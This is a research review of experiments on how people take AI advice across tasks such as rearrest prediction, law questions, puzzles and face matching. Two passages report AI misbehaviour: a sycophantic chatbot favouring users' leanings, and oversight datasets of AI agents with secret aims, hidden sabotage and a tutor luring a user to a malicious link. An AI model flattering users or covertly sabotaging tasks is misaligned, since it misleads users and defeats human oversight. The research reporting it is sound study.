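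The dermatologists changed a smaller share of their answers than the participants in any lay task. Their accuracy rose by only about 6 points, although the advice was more than 15 points more accurate than they were. Medicine as a subject is only one possible explanation, because the dermatologists were also experts and unpaid, and their advice came from a different source.

### Advisers that make different mistakes

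Two equally accurate advisers can be wrong about different cases. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested whether people prefer an adviser that makes the same mistakes they would. The three tasks were judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting rearrest, and predicting whether someone on a speed date would want to see their partner again.

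The researchers first learned which questions people find hard by having 305 people answer them without advice. They then created the advice by taking the correct answers and reversing some of them. The human-like adviser was wrong on the questions that most people got wrong, its opposite was wrong on questions that most people got right, and a third adviser was wrong at random. Each adviser had two versions. One was about as accurate as a majority vote of the participants (76% for age, 60% for rearrest and 64% for dating), and the other was 84% accurate in every task.

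Two defendants from the rearrest task show the difference. About nine in ten people predicted that both would reoffend, but only one did. The human-like adviser predicted that both would, so it was wrong about the one who didn't. The opposite adviser predicted that neither would, so it was wrong about the one who did.

Another 596 people took part in the main experiment, each with one adviser and one task. They answered 25 questions with feedback on their own and the adviser's accuracy, then 25 more for money. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched to it 43% of the time if the adviser made human-like mistakes, 31% if it made random ones and 26% if it made the opposite ones. People also rated the human-like adviser as more accurate than its opposite, although the two were equally accurate. As with the labels, people made more use of advice from the adviser they believed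 was more competent.

The result reverses if we count all cases instead of only the disagreements. Agreement with the advice rose by about 10 points with the human-like adviser and 14 points with its opposite. The human-like adviser had fewer opportunities to change people's minds because it contradicted their first answers in about 26% of cases, compared with 57% for its opposite.

Whether the adviser or the task mattered more also depends on the measure. The adviser had the larger effect on switching, and the task had the larger effect on the overall rise in agreement. In regressions that include both, people were about 15 points more likely to switch to the human-like adviser than to its opposite, and 11 points less likely to switch in the age task than in the rearrest task. The more accurate versions raised switching by 18 points, more than either difference. For the overall rise in agreement,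 these advisers differed by about 5 points and these tasks by about 7.

The rearrest and dating tasks differ greatly in subject and stakes, but people without advice were right 59% of the time in both. People who got advice switched at similar rates in these two tasks (the 3-point difference was not statistically significant) and less in the age task, where people without advice were right 72% of the time. This fits the idea that measurable task features, such as how well people do alone, matter more than the subject. But with only three tasks, any other feature peculiar to judging photographs could explain the result equally well.

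Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe their findings as robust across the tasks because the effect of similarity remained significant after they controlled for the task. That control accounts only for the task's main effect. They graph the results for each task but report no interaction between similarity and task, so the evidence for transfer is a consistent general pattern without an estimate of how much the effect varied between tasks.

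The researchers used a regression to test whether the effect of similarity depended on the advice being correct. People switched to the human-like adviser 47% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. For its opposite, the figures were 36% and 12%. The researchers conclude that similarity does not help people tell good advice from bad. Judging by these figures, it may even make this harder, probably because people notice more readily when an adviser gets easy questions wrong.

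Unlike a change of label, this change to the adviser also alters which pieces of advice are correct, so it is only partly a test of advice type. To make the same change in a new task, a designer would first have to learn which mistakes people make there.

### One, three or five advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment in which 348 people from a Japanese crowdworking site received advice from one or more AIs. Each person judged 50 cases in a single task, predicting either income, rearrest or dating decisions. The advisers were simple decision trees, each correct on exactly 70% of the cases, and a language model put their reasons into ordinary sentences. In the main study, 260 people saw one, three or five advisers.

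The table shows how often people switched to the answer that most of the AIs favoured.

| | Income | Rearrest | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs | 64% | 40% | 45% |
| Five AIs | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Three AIs, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, one dissenting | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, one dissenting | 74% | 38% | 42% |
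| Five AIs, two dissenting | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three AIs with faces, names and a conversational tone | 63% | 41% | 52% |

Within a task, the number of advisers changed switching by at most 10 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. For a given number of advisers, the task changed switching by 20 to 24 points. With a single AI, the difference between the income and rearrest tasks was 21 points (95% interval about 7 to 35, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations). Differences in adviser accuracy or task difficulty don't easily explain this gap, because every adviser had the same accuracy and the researchers had chosen tasks of similar difficulty.

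Participants' comments suggest some reasons for the differences between tasks. One person doing the rearrest task wrote that they couldn't let the AI take responsibility, and one doing the dating task wrote that it "judged mechanically". But people didn't always switch more often on tasks where they thought more highly of the AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, people with a single AI rated their agreement that it was more intelligent than they were at 3.5 for income, 3.4 for rearrest and 2.7 for dating, yet they switched less often for rearrest than for dating. High stakes may make people keep their own answers even when they respect the adviser.

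In two of the tasks, people made more accurate final decisions with advice from three AIs than with advice from one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one. In the rearrest task, the number of advisers had no significant effect on accuracy.

The researchers tested the effect of extra advisers separately within each task and did not test whether it differed between tasks. A significant result in one task and a non-significant result in another can come from effects of similar size, so these tests do not show that extra advisers help with income and dating but not with rearrest. The study was also unlikely to detect a moderate interaction. Moving from one AI to three raised switching by 10 points for income and 2 for dating. The 8-point difference between these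 effects has a 95% interval of about −10 to 26, which includes both no interaction and a very large one.

Agreement among the AIs had a much greater effect than their number. With five AIs, people switched more often when all of them agreed than when two dissented, by between 37 points (dating) and 58 points (income). These differences are larger than most of the differences between tasks. In every task, people switched most when the AIs were unanimous, less with one dissenter and least with two, but the size of each step was less consistent. A single dissenter reduced switching by 29 points for rearrest and 23 for dating, but by only 14 for income, where the reduction was not significant.

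Agreement among the AIs depended on the cases and AIs the researchers happened to sample, not on random assignment. AIs tend to agree when a case is clear, and in a clear case someone who disagrees with them has good reason to reconsider. The clarity of the cases may therefore explain part of the effect, so a designer who only hid the dissenting opinions would probably not produce all of it.

The last row of the table comes from a second study with 88 new people, in which the AIs had photographs of faces, human names and a conversational style. Reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly from those with the ordinary panels in any task, but the AIs seemed more useful in the dating task and people felt more in control in the income task. The researchers compared the new participants with people from the first study instead of assigning everyone at random, so small effects are uncertain.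 Still, a human face changed reliance little in these tasks, and Vodrahalli and colleagues likewise found that a human icon had only a modest effect.

### Advisers that share a person's decision or reasons

All the tasks so far have correct answers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's advice on personal dilemmas that have none. They measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a standard questionnaire. Each person then read eight dilemmas, with replies from three AI advisers.

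One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended the party, but because going would show competence and strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. The first adviser matched the person's values in both its decision and its reasons, the second only in its decision, and the third only in its reasons.

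Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only the decision 29% of the time. The preference for the first over each of the others was statistically significant. (The "matching" decision was the one that a person's questionnaire scores favoured, which is not necessarily the one they would have made.)

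The researchers then offered the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment, dividing a charitable donation or screening job applicants. Participants chose an adviser to consult and one to act for them, or declined to use any. They also decided whether to let an adviser draft replies to friends. The adviser that shared both gained 12.9 points relative to the one that shared only people's reasons, and participants no longer reliably preferred any of the three.

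Park and colleagues relate this shift partly to the greater control that people were giving the AI. But the preference was already absent when people chose whom to consult and kept full control themselves. The new tasks covered different subjects from the dilemmas, and participants now had to choose between advisers without seeing their advice. Either change could have removed the preference, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects.

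The new tasks allow a cleaner comparison because people considered both consulting an adviser and letting it act in the same six situations. They declined to use any adviser in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about letting it act. The type of task had a much smaller effect than the AI's role. People declined to consult an adviser 11% of the time in personal matters, such as an apology, and 13% of the time in tasks that affected others, such as screening applicants. When the choice was about letting it act, they declined 37% and 40% of the time, respectively. However, letting an AI act goes beyond advice because the person no longer makes the final decision.

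The choice of adviser varied somewhat more with the kind of task. When choosing an adviser to consult, participants picked the one that shared both its decision and its reasons 41% of the time in personal matters and 34% of the time in tasks that affected others. The share for the adviser that gave only its reasons rose from 29% to 36%. Park and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory and report no test of the interaction. All the choices about the new tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers never measured whether anyone changed a decision after reading the advice. The study therefore offers evidence about which advisers people want, but little about how much they would rely on them.

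## Experiments that change what the advice shows in several tasks

People usually add explanations to an AI's answers to make wrong answers easier to notice. To learn whether explanations do this equally well in different tasks, researchers need to test the same formats in several tasks. This is difficult because the format tends to depend on the kind of data. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists earlier experiments by task and type of explanation. The AI highlighted words in experiments on fake reviews and toxic comments, showed how important each piece of information was in those on income, rearrest and apartment prices, and marked areas of the picture in those on images. Comparing a text experiment with an image experiment therefore usually means comparing two formats as well as two tasks.

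### When the person and the AI are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier evidence that explanations improve decisions. In the eight experiments they reviewed, people helped by an AI that explained its advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

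Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The three tasks were judging the sentiment of 50 beer reviews, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions like those in the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews, and people working alone in pilot tests were right on 87%. The figures were 84% and 85% for the book reviews, and 65% and 67% for the reasoning questions.

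Each condition in each task had about 100 people. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, or explanations of its two most likely answers. Another group saw an "adaptive" format that explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. For law questions, they were one or two sentences based on a test-preparation book, because the researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones. People saw the advice together with the case and got feedback after each answer.

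In all three tasks, people shown only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, accuracy rose from 82% to 89%. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any task. The estimate for beer reviews is quite precise, with a 95% interval of about −2.5 to 0.6 percentage points for the effect of explaining the AI's answer, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

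The three tasks agree so far, but overall accuracy combines two effects that can cancel each other. In the beer and law tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The net effect depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in 84% of cases, a 1-point gain on correct advice offsets a loss of about 5 points on incorrect advice. If it is right in 65%, the same gain offsets a loss of less than 2 points. An explanation that increased agreement with the AI equally in both tasks could therefore raise accuracy in one and lower it in the other.

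The book reviews were an exception to this pattern. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people did 5% better with an explanation than with the confidence figure alone. This is surprising because the beer and book tasks were almost identical, with the same question, kind of model, highlighting method and AI accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from which cases the AI got wrong. Most of its mistakes about books were on reviews that people found easy, and it was seldom right on the ones they found hard, so people could see its errors and had little to gain from it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for law. This fits the finding by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that people switch less often to an adviser that gets easy questions wrong. But the AI was wrong on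 only eight reviews in each set, and everyone saw the same eight. One or two odd reviews could have produced the difference between beer and books, and testing more people wouldn't show whether they did.

Two other effects were more consistent, appearing in all three tasks. When the AI's confidence was low, people agreed with it less if the explanation also covered the second answer. More people also found the AI useful with the adaptive format and human-written explanations than with confidence alone, by 13 percentage points for beer, 16 for books and 18 for law. Neither effect improved the final decisions, so a format's popularity seems to carry over between tasks better than any benefit to accuracy.

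In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in two quite different tasks, a game called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task, with similar results. Explanations did not reduce the errors people make by relying too much on an automated system, and sometimes increased them, although people finished faster.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

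In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) chose two tasks because people know more about one than the other. In the first, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the second, 561 participants predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first subject.

In each task, there were five conditions. One group saw only the model's prediction. The other four also saw one of the following:

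- feature importance, which shows how much the model relies on each piece of information
- feature contribution, which shows how far each piece of information pushed this prediction one way or the other
- nearest neighbours, which are similar cases from the data
- a counterfactual, which shows what would have to be different for the prediction to change

Each participant judged 32 cases, answering before and after the advice. The model's predictions had high confidence in some cases and low confidence in others. Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, notice when its predictions were uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

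They concluded that the effects were "largely different" between tasks in which people have different levels of expertise. This is a direct claim that format and task interact. The study tested the same four explanations in both tasks, which most of the literature doesn't do. The reason they give for the difference is less well supported, because the two tasks differ in many ways besides familiarity. For example, predicting a defendant's future raises moral questions that a patch of forest doesn't.

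The result is compatible with the consistent overall accuracy that Bansal and colleagues found across their three tasks. Those tasks all needed only common sense, so if familiarity is what matters, explanations should have had similar effects in all of them. But the result means that similar findings in familiar tasks are a weak basis for predicting the effect of explanations in an unfamiliar one.

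### An explanation that helped in one task only

The largest difference between tasks comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, in which Cohen, Feng and colleagues report three experiments with university students. Two used visual puzzles, in which participants chose the missing panel of a grid of shapes from eight options. The third used law-school admission questions with four options.

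The first was a small experiment that showed the AI's answer and its explanation separately. Each of 27 students solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it, with a chance to change their own answer each time. The explanation was either a text by a language model or a heatmap marking the parts of the picture that most affected the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and barely changed after the explanation, at 48.8%. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at the start and 3.61 after the answer, and rose to 3.81 only after the explanation. Students adopted a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident, which agrees with the results from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four lay tasks.

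The other two experiments compared formats between groups of 20 people, each of whom answered ten questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly six of the ten in every condition, which meant that anyone who always followed it would score 60%.

In the puzzle experiment, 100 people worked alone or with one of four formats of AI advice: the answer alone, the answer with a language model's explanation, the answer with a heatmap, or the answer with a probability for each option. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time. People with AI advice were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, and the four formats did not differ significantly. Advice therefore raised accuracy by at least 28.9 points, while the formats differed by at most 7. This task alone would be good grounds for concluding that accuracy depends on whether people get advice and hardly at all on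 its format.

In the law experiment, 80 people saw the answer alone, or the answer with a language model's explanation, an expert's explanation or probabilities. Accuracy was 72.5% with the language model's explanations and 48.5% with the answer alone, and the language model's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than each of the other formats. The table compares the language model's explanations with probabilities in both tasks, and includes the law results for the answer alone and the expert's explanations. The puzzle accuracy for explanations is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the six-to-four split.

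| Task | Format | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
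| Law questions | Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

With explanations instead of probabilities, people were 3.5 points less accurate on the puzzles and 25.5 points more accurate on the law questions, a difference of 29 points between the two effects. Cohen and colleagues analysed the two experiments separately and did not test this interaction. As a rough check, if scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 20 points, the difference would have a standard error of about 9 and a 95% interval of about 11 to 47. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, even with 20 people in a group.

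Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and in both experiments these explanations did little to improve accuracy. In the same task, the language model's explanations led to accuracy 17 points higher. A reviewer would classify both kinds of text as "answer with an explanation", but the difference in accuracy between them was larger than the difference between the best and worst formats in the puzzle task. A rule about whether explanations help with law questions would therefore be wrong for one of them.

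### What else differed between the puzzles and the law questions

Even if the effect of format really differs between these two experiments, the difference in task may not be the cause, because the researchers also changed several other things.

The law and puzzle experiments used different AI models. ChatGPT-5 produced all the law answers, explanations and probabilities. In the puzzle experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, wrote the explanations, and a specialised image network produced the heatmaps and probabilities. Claude sometimes miscounted the shapes in a puzzle, so for some items the researchers told it how many there were. The puzzle explanations may simply have been worse than the law explanations.

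The explanations also differed in content. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the answer it thought best, while for the law questions they asked ChatGPT for a short explanation of every option. Only people with law questions could therefore compare the AI's case for its choice with what it had written about the other options. This difference alone might account for much of the gap in how often people corrected wrong advice, and a designer could change it without changing the task.

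The probabilities also differed between the tasks. The image network often spread its probabilities over several options, so people solving the puzzles could see that its answer was uncertain. ChatGPT's probabilities were the figures it wrote when asked how confident it was, and it often gave a very high one to a wrong answer. Showing probabilities may not have helped on the law questions because they contained little information. People solving the puzzles had more information in the probabilities than they used. A simple rule that took the network's answer when its first choice led its second by more than 10 points, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have scored 69.5%, while those people scored 60.5%.

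The puzzles varied between conditions because the researchers needed ten for each adviser, six of which it answered correctly. Small differences among the puzzle formats could therefore be due to difficulty. The law experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the answer alone helped. The law students scored 11.5 points lower than they would have by always following the AI.

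The students had scientific or technical backgrounds. They needed enough English to take part, but the researchers didn't test how well they knew it. If many were reading in a second language, a plain summary of each option may have been more useful to them than it would be to American law applicants.

For the law questions, the paper reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for differences in final accuracy and for differences in how often people corrected wrong advice. Two outcomes would rarely give identical values to two decimal places, so one of them is probably a mistake. The value seems to belong to accuracy, because the reported overlap between the explanation group's scores and those of each of the other groups implies a statistic of about 22 to 24. The statistic for correcting wrong advice is probably smaller, because the groups differed less on that outcome and it was measured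 with only four questions per person. Until someone recalculates that statistic from the data, the finding that explanations improved accuracy on law questions is better supported than the finding that they helped people catch errors.

### Thirty decisions at once

Experiments with two or three tasks can show that an effect varies between tasks but give little idea of how much. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used 30 tasks, including dividing an investment, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with a stranger and contributing to a common fund. They took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick ones that suited their hypothesis.

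Each of 1,500 people made ten of the decisions. After reading about a decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then made a final choice, either immediately, after discussing the decision with an ordinary chatbot, or after discussing it with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured polarization, the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

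Even the ordinary chatbot tended to side with its user. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that did not. Yet it reduced polarization by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the conversation outweighed the flattery, and accuracy did improve in the tasks that had correct answers. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the 29-point difference grew to 59 points and the reduction in polarization was smaller. The content of the advice therefore mattered, but even this chatbot did not polarize choices compared with no conversation.

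The ordinary chatbot significantly reduced polarization in 10 of the 30 tasks and significantly increased it in one, at the 10% significance level. The true effect could still be similar across tasks, because the estimate for each task is imprecise. About 500 people did each task, with roughly a third in each condition. If their leanings were evenly split, the estimate for one task has a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations, nearly as large as the average effect. If the true effect were exactly 0.22 in every task, we would expect about nine significant reductions.

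The same counts are also compatible with true effects that vary a lot between tasks. If their standard deviation were 0.2, we would expect ten or eleven significant reductions and about one significant increase, and the chatbot would actually increase polarization in roughly one task in seven. To distinguish these possibilities, we need an estimate of the spread rather than the number of significant results. Thirty tasks are enough to estimate it fairly well, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.3 times the observed value.

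Conlon and Schwardmann found that the effect did not differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks, moral and non-moral tasks, strategic and non-strategic tasks, or complex and simple tasks. These broad labels don't seem to predict well whatever variation exists. This is the best evidence so far that an effect of AI advice can hold across many topics, although most of it concerns having a conversation at all and only part concerns what the conversation contains.

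The experiment also tested how well experts can predict an effect in tasks like these. Of 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences, 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to increase polarization. Most were wrong about the direction of the average effect, so expert judgement is a poor substitute for testing several tasks.

### The AI's two likeliest answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had 420 people answer questions from many datasets on their own. They then chose questions on which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, had low confidence. Another 46 people answered these after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions in the final analysis, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without the advice to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

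The table breaks this down by dataset. In the last three, people read a conversation or a record of an AI's actions and decided whether its behaviour was suspicious.

| Dataset | Questions | Alone | With two answers | Change in points | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 20 | 31.7% | 36.7% | +5.0 | 30.0% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 35.4% | 54.2% | +18.8 | 62.5% |
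| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 46 | 20.3% | 26.8% | +6.5 | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 36.1% | 44.4% | +8.3 | 33.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11 | 3.0% | 12.1% | +9.1 | 0.0% |
| Hidden Agenda (a tutor with a secret aim) | 7 | 57.1% | 85.7% | +28.6 | 85.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (hidden sabotage) | 6 | 22.2% | 44.4% | +22.2 | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies (defending false answers) | 4 | 83.3% | 75.0% | −8.3 | 75.0% |

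Accuracy rose in seven of the eight datasets, by 5 to 29 points. The three largest gains came where the AI was far more accurate than people alone, and the only loss came where it was clearly less accurate. The correlation between the gain and the AI's advantage is about 0.8. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because both figures subtract the same unaided accuracy, and some datasets contributed only a handful of questions. But Vodrahalli and colleagues' results had the same pattern, with larger gains where the advice was better than people's own answers. Much of the apparent difference between subject areas may therefore come from how much more accurate the AI is than people in each one.

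The study has no group that saw a single answer, so it can't separate the effect of showing two answers from the effect of getting any advice at all. The people who got advice were also recruited in a separate round, which makes the comparison weaker than one with random assignment.

People improved more on questions the AI got right (by 17.4 points) than on those it got wrong (by 5.3 points). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, because only the first gain was significant. The gains differ by 12 points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 26, so the evidence of a difference is suggestive. People also adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, which is stronger evidence of overreliance.

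The effect of a second kind of support depended far more on the task. The model broke each question into smaller ones, people answered those where its confidence was low, and the model combined the answers. This isn't advice in the usual sense, because the model gave the final answer. Accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.3% on the long stories, but it fell from 36.1% to 16.7% on the science questions and was zero on all three deception datasets. Xu and colleagues found the cause by reading the smaller questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a gardener to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Average accuracy over all the datasets was 26.3%, compared with 28.4% for people alone, a small difference that hides both the successes and the failures.

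### The cost of checking the advice

One explanation for these differences is that advice helps people when they can easily check it. Raees and Papangelis described the general account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the value of being right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue for a version of this account in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making*. They argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and that overreliance is not an inevitable feature of human thinking. They also report situations in which explanations reduced overreliance.

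The expected benefit of checking is the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the chance that checking will lead to the right answer, multiplied by the value of being right. A person should check if that benefit exceeds the effort. An explanation can make checking more worthwhile by reducing the effort or by making a check more likely to succeed. If it only makes the answer more convincing, people will check less and overrely more.

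In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on 35% of law questions and 16% of reviews, so people had more errors to find in the law task. But a law question took about a minute, compared with 17 seconds for a review. Among people who mentioned using the explanations, about 17% in the review tasks but only 2% in the law task said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Just 17 people across all three tasks said this, so the percentages are based on small numbers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking an explanation took more effort in the law task. More people, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews, said the highlighting had helped them read faster. That also reduces effort, but it could lead someone to skip a sentence that contradicts the AI.

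Xu and colleagues came to a similar view after reading the questions on which suggestions helped or misled people. People adopted a correct suggestion they would otherwise have missed on 24 questions, ten of which were about long stories. Finding the answer in a long story takes a lot of reading, but someone given a possible answer can look for the passage that would confirm it. A wrong suggestion led people away from the right answer on 15 questions, eight of which required web research. People were free to search, but searching was tedious, and accepting the suggestion let them avoid it. But long stories also supplied seven of the 20 questions on which people rejected a correct suggestion, and many of those people seemed to have made up their minds while reading.

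The same idea could apply to the visual puzzles. To check a written explanation of a puzzle, a person has to translate each sentence back into shapes and positions. A law question and its explanation are both text, so the person can compare them directly. Cohen and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for their results, along with differences in model, explanation quality and probabilities.

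Explanations seemed hard to check in Bansal and colleagues' law task, but Cohen and colleagues found that explanations worked best in their law task. The effort of checking must therefore depend on the particular explanation as well as the subject. An explanation that covers every option may make a hard question much easier to check than two sentences in favour of one option. Differences in effort also can't explain why explanations did harm when the AI was wrong about beer reviews but not when it was wrong about book reviews, because checking a highlighted review takes about the same effort in both.

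In most of these studies, researchers inferred the effort of checking after seeing the results, from comments or from the nature of the questions. To use that effort to predict a format's effect in a new task, they would have to measure it beforehand, for example by timing how long people take to check whether an explanation is correct. They could then vary that time while keeping the subject the same.

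## Experiments on presence, timing and format within one task

When everyone in an experiment does the same task, researchers can separate four things that comparisons between tasks often mix: whether people get advice, when they see it, what it shows, and whether it is correct. They have done this with tasks about defendants, faces, job applicants and used cars.

### Advice compared with no advice

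In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether each of 50 real defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw a simple statistical model's prediction, and then predicted again. The researchers told them that the model predicted correctly for 68% of defendants.

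People changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6% (95% interval about 6% to 9%). Agreement with the model rose from 71.7% to 77.3%. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, which implies that about 230 of the changes corrected a mistake and about 160 introduced one. When the model's prediction differed from their first answer, people switched to it 23% of the time.

The model's advice seems to have made people more lenient because the model predicted new crimes less often than they did, not because they found lenient advice more persuasive. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that lenient advice had more effect, because 260 of the changes were toward predicting no new crime and only 130 were toward predicting one. But the model contradicted 1,149 first answers by predicting no new crime, and only 309 by predicting one. The published counts imply that people switched in at most 23% of the first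 kind of disagreement and at least 26% of the second.

The researchers also tried to increase the effect of advice, testing about 20 new people in each condition. Telling people the true outcome after every case made no noticeable difference. Paying them for correct predictions changed the share of altered answers by −0.2 points (interval about −4 to 4), so an effect half the size of the original 7.6% is still possible. Paying them to agree with the model roughly doubled the share.

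*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a much larger experiment on a similar task. Each of 1,096 people estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the risk that each of 50 defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. One group received no advice. Another always saw a statistical model's estimate after giving their own, which they could then revise.

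The main score was 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not. Advice clearly raised the average score, from 0.719 to 0.770, a gain of 0.051 (95% interval about 0.040 to 0.062). But the advised group still did no better than if they had answered 30% for every defendant, which would have scored about 0.78. The model alone scored about 0.80.

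### When the advice appears

Noti and Chen mainly studied whether people should always get advice. They trained a second model to predict, from the defendant's details and the person's own estimate, whether the advice would be more accurate than that estimate. One group saw advice only when the second model predicted it would be more accurate, which was in 37% of cases. Another group saw advice in randomly chosen cases. A third saw it only when it was more accurate, which the researchers could arrange because they knew the outcomes.

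| When people saw the advice | Participants | Squared-error score | Absolute-error score | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 220 | 0.770 | 0.578 | 0.32 |
| At random | 200 | 0.755 | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| When a model expected it to help | 218 | 0.781 | 0.622 | 0.81 |
| Only when it was more accurate | 200 | 0.825 | 0.653 | 0.79 |

On the squared-error score, choosing when to advise added 0.011 over always advising (interval about 0.002 to 0.020), roughly a fifth of what advice itself added. On the absolute-error score, which is 1 minus the absolute error, choosing when to advise added more than advice itself did (0.044 compared with 0.018).

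The squared-error score is the better guide because it rewards people for reporting their true estimate of the risk, and the researchers based bonuses on it. The absolute-error score rewards extreme answers. Since only about a third of the defendants broke their release terms, someone who put everyone's risk at zero would have scored about 0.67, more than any group in the table. The model never gave an estimate of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving that answer, while people with selective advice gave it 11% of the time. This probably explains part of the selective-advice group's advantage on the absolute-error score.

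People gave advice much more weight when they saw it only some of the time. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect", and in the random group, people who got advice less often did give it more weight. But the system also withheld advice whenever a person's estimate already matched the model's, so people whose estimates often matched got less advice. The example message for selective advice also included a warning that the person's estimate was likely to have a high error, while the group that always got advice saw only the model's estimate. The random group got no such warning but gave advice nearly as much weight as the selective group, so the warning can't fully explain the effect.

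Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the timing of advice in three preregistered experiments, publishing their plans in advance. People living in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces each. For half of the pairs they saw the AI's answer at once, and for the other half only if they pressed a key, which they did 26.5% of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 0.93 times as high with advice on request as with immediate advice (95% interval 0.82 to 1.05), so any overall effect of timing was small. In the second experiment, all 77 people saw the AI's answer at once, and the researchers varied whether a percentage for the similarity of the faces appeared with it or only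 on request. This had no significant effect on accuracy either.

The third experiment included a condition without advice, so the effects of presence and timing can be compared directly. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the AI's answer shown at once, and 40 in which the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted their own. Compared with no advice, showing the answer at once multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.87 (1.56 to 2.24), and showing it only after a disagreement multiplied them by 2.19 (1.81 to 2.63). The difference between the two timings was not significant.

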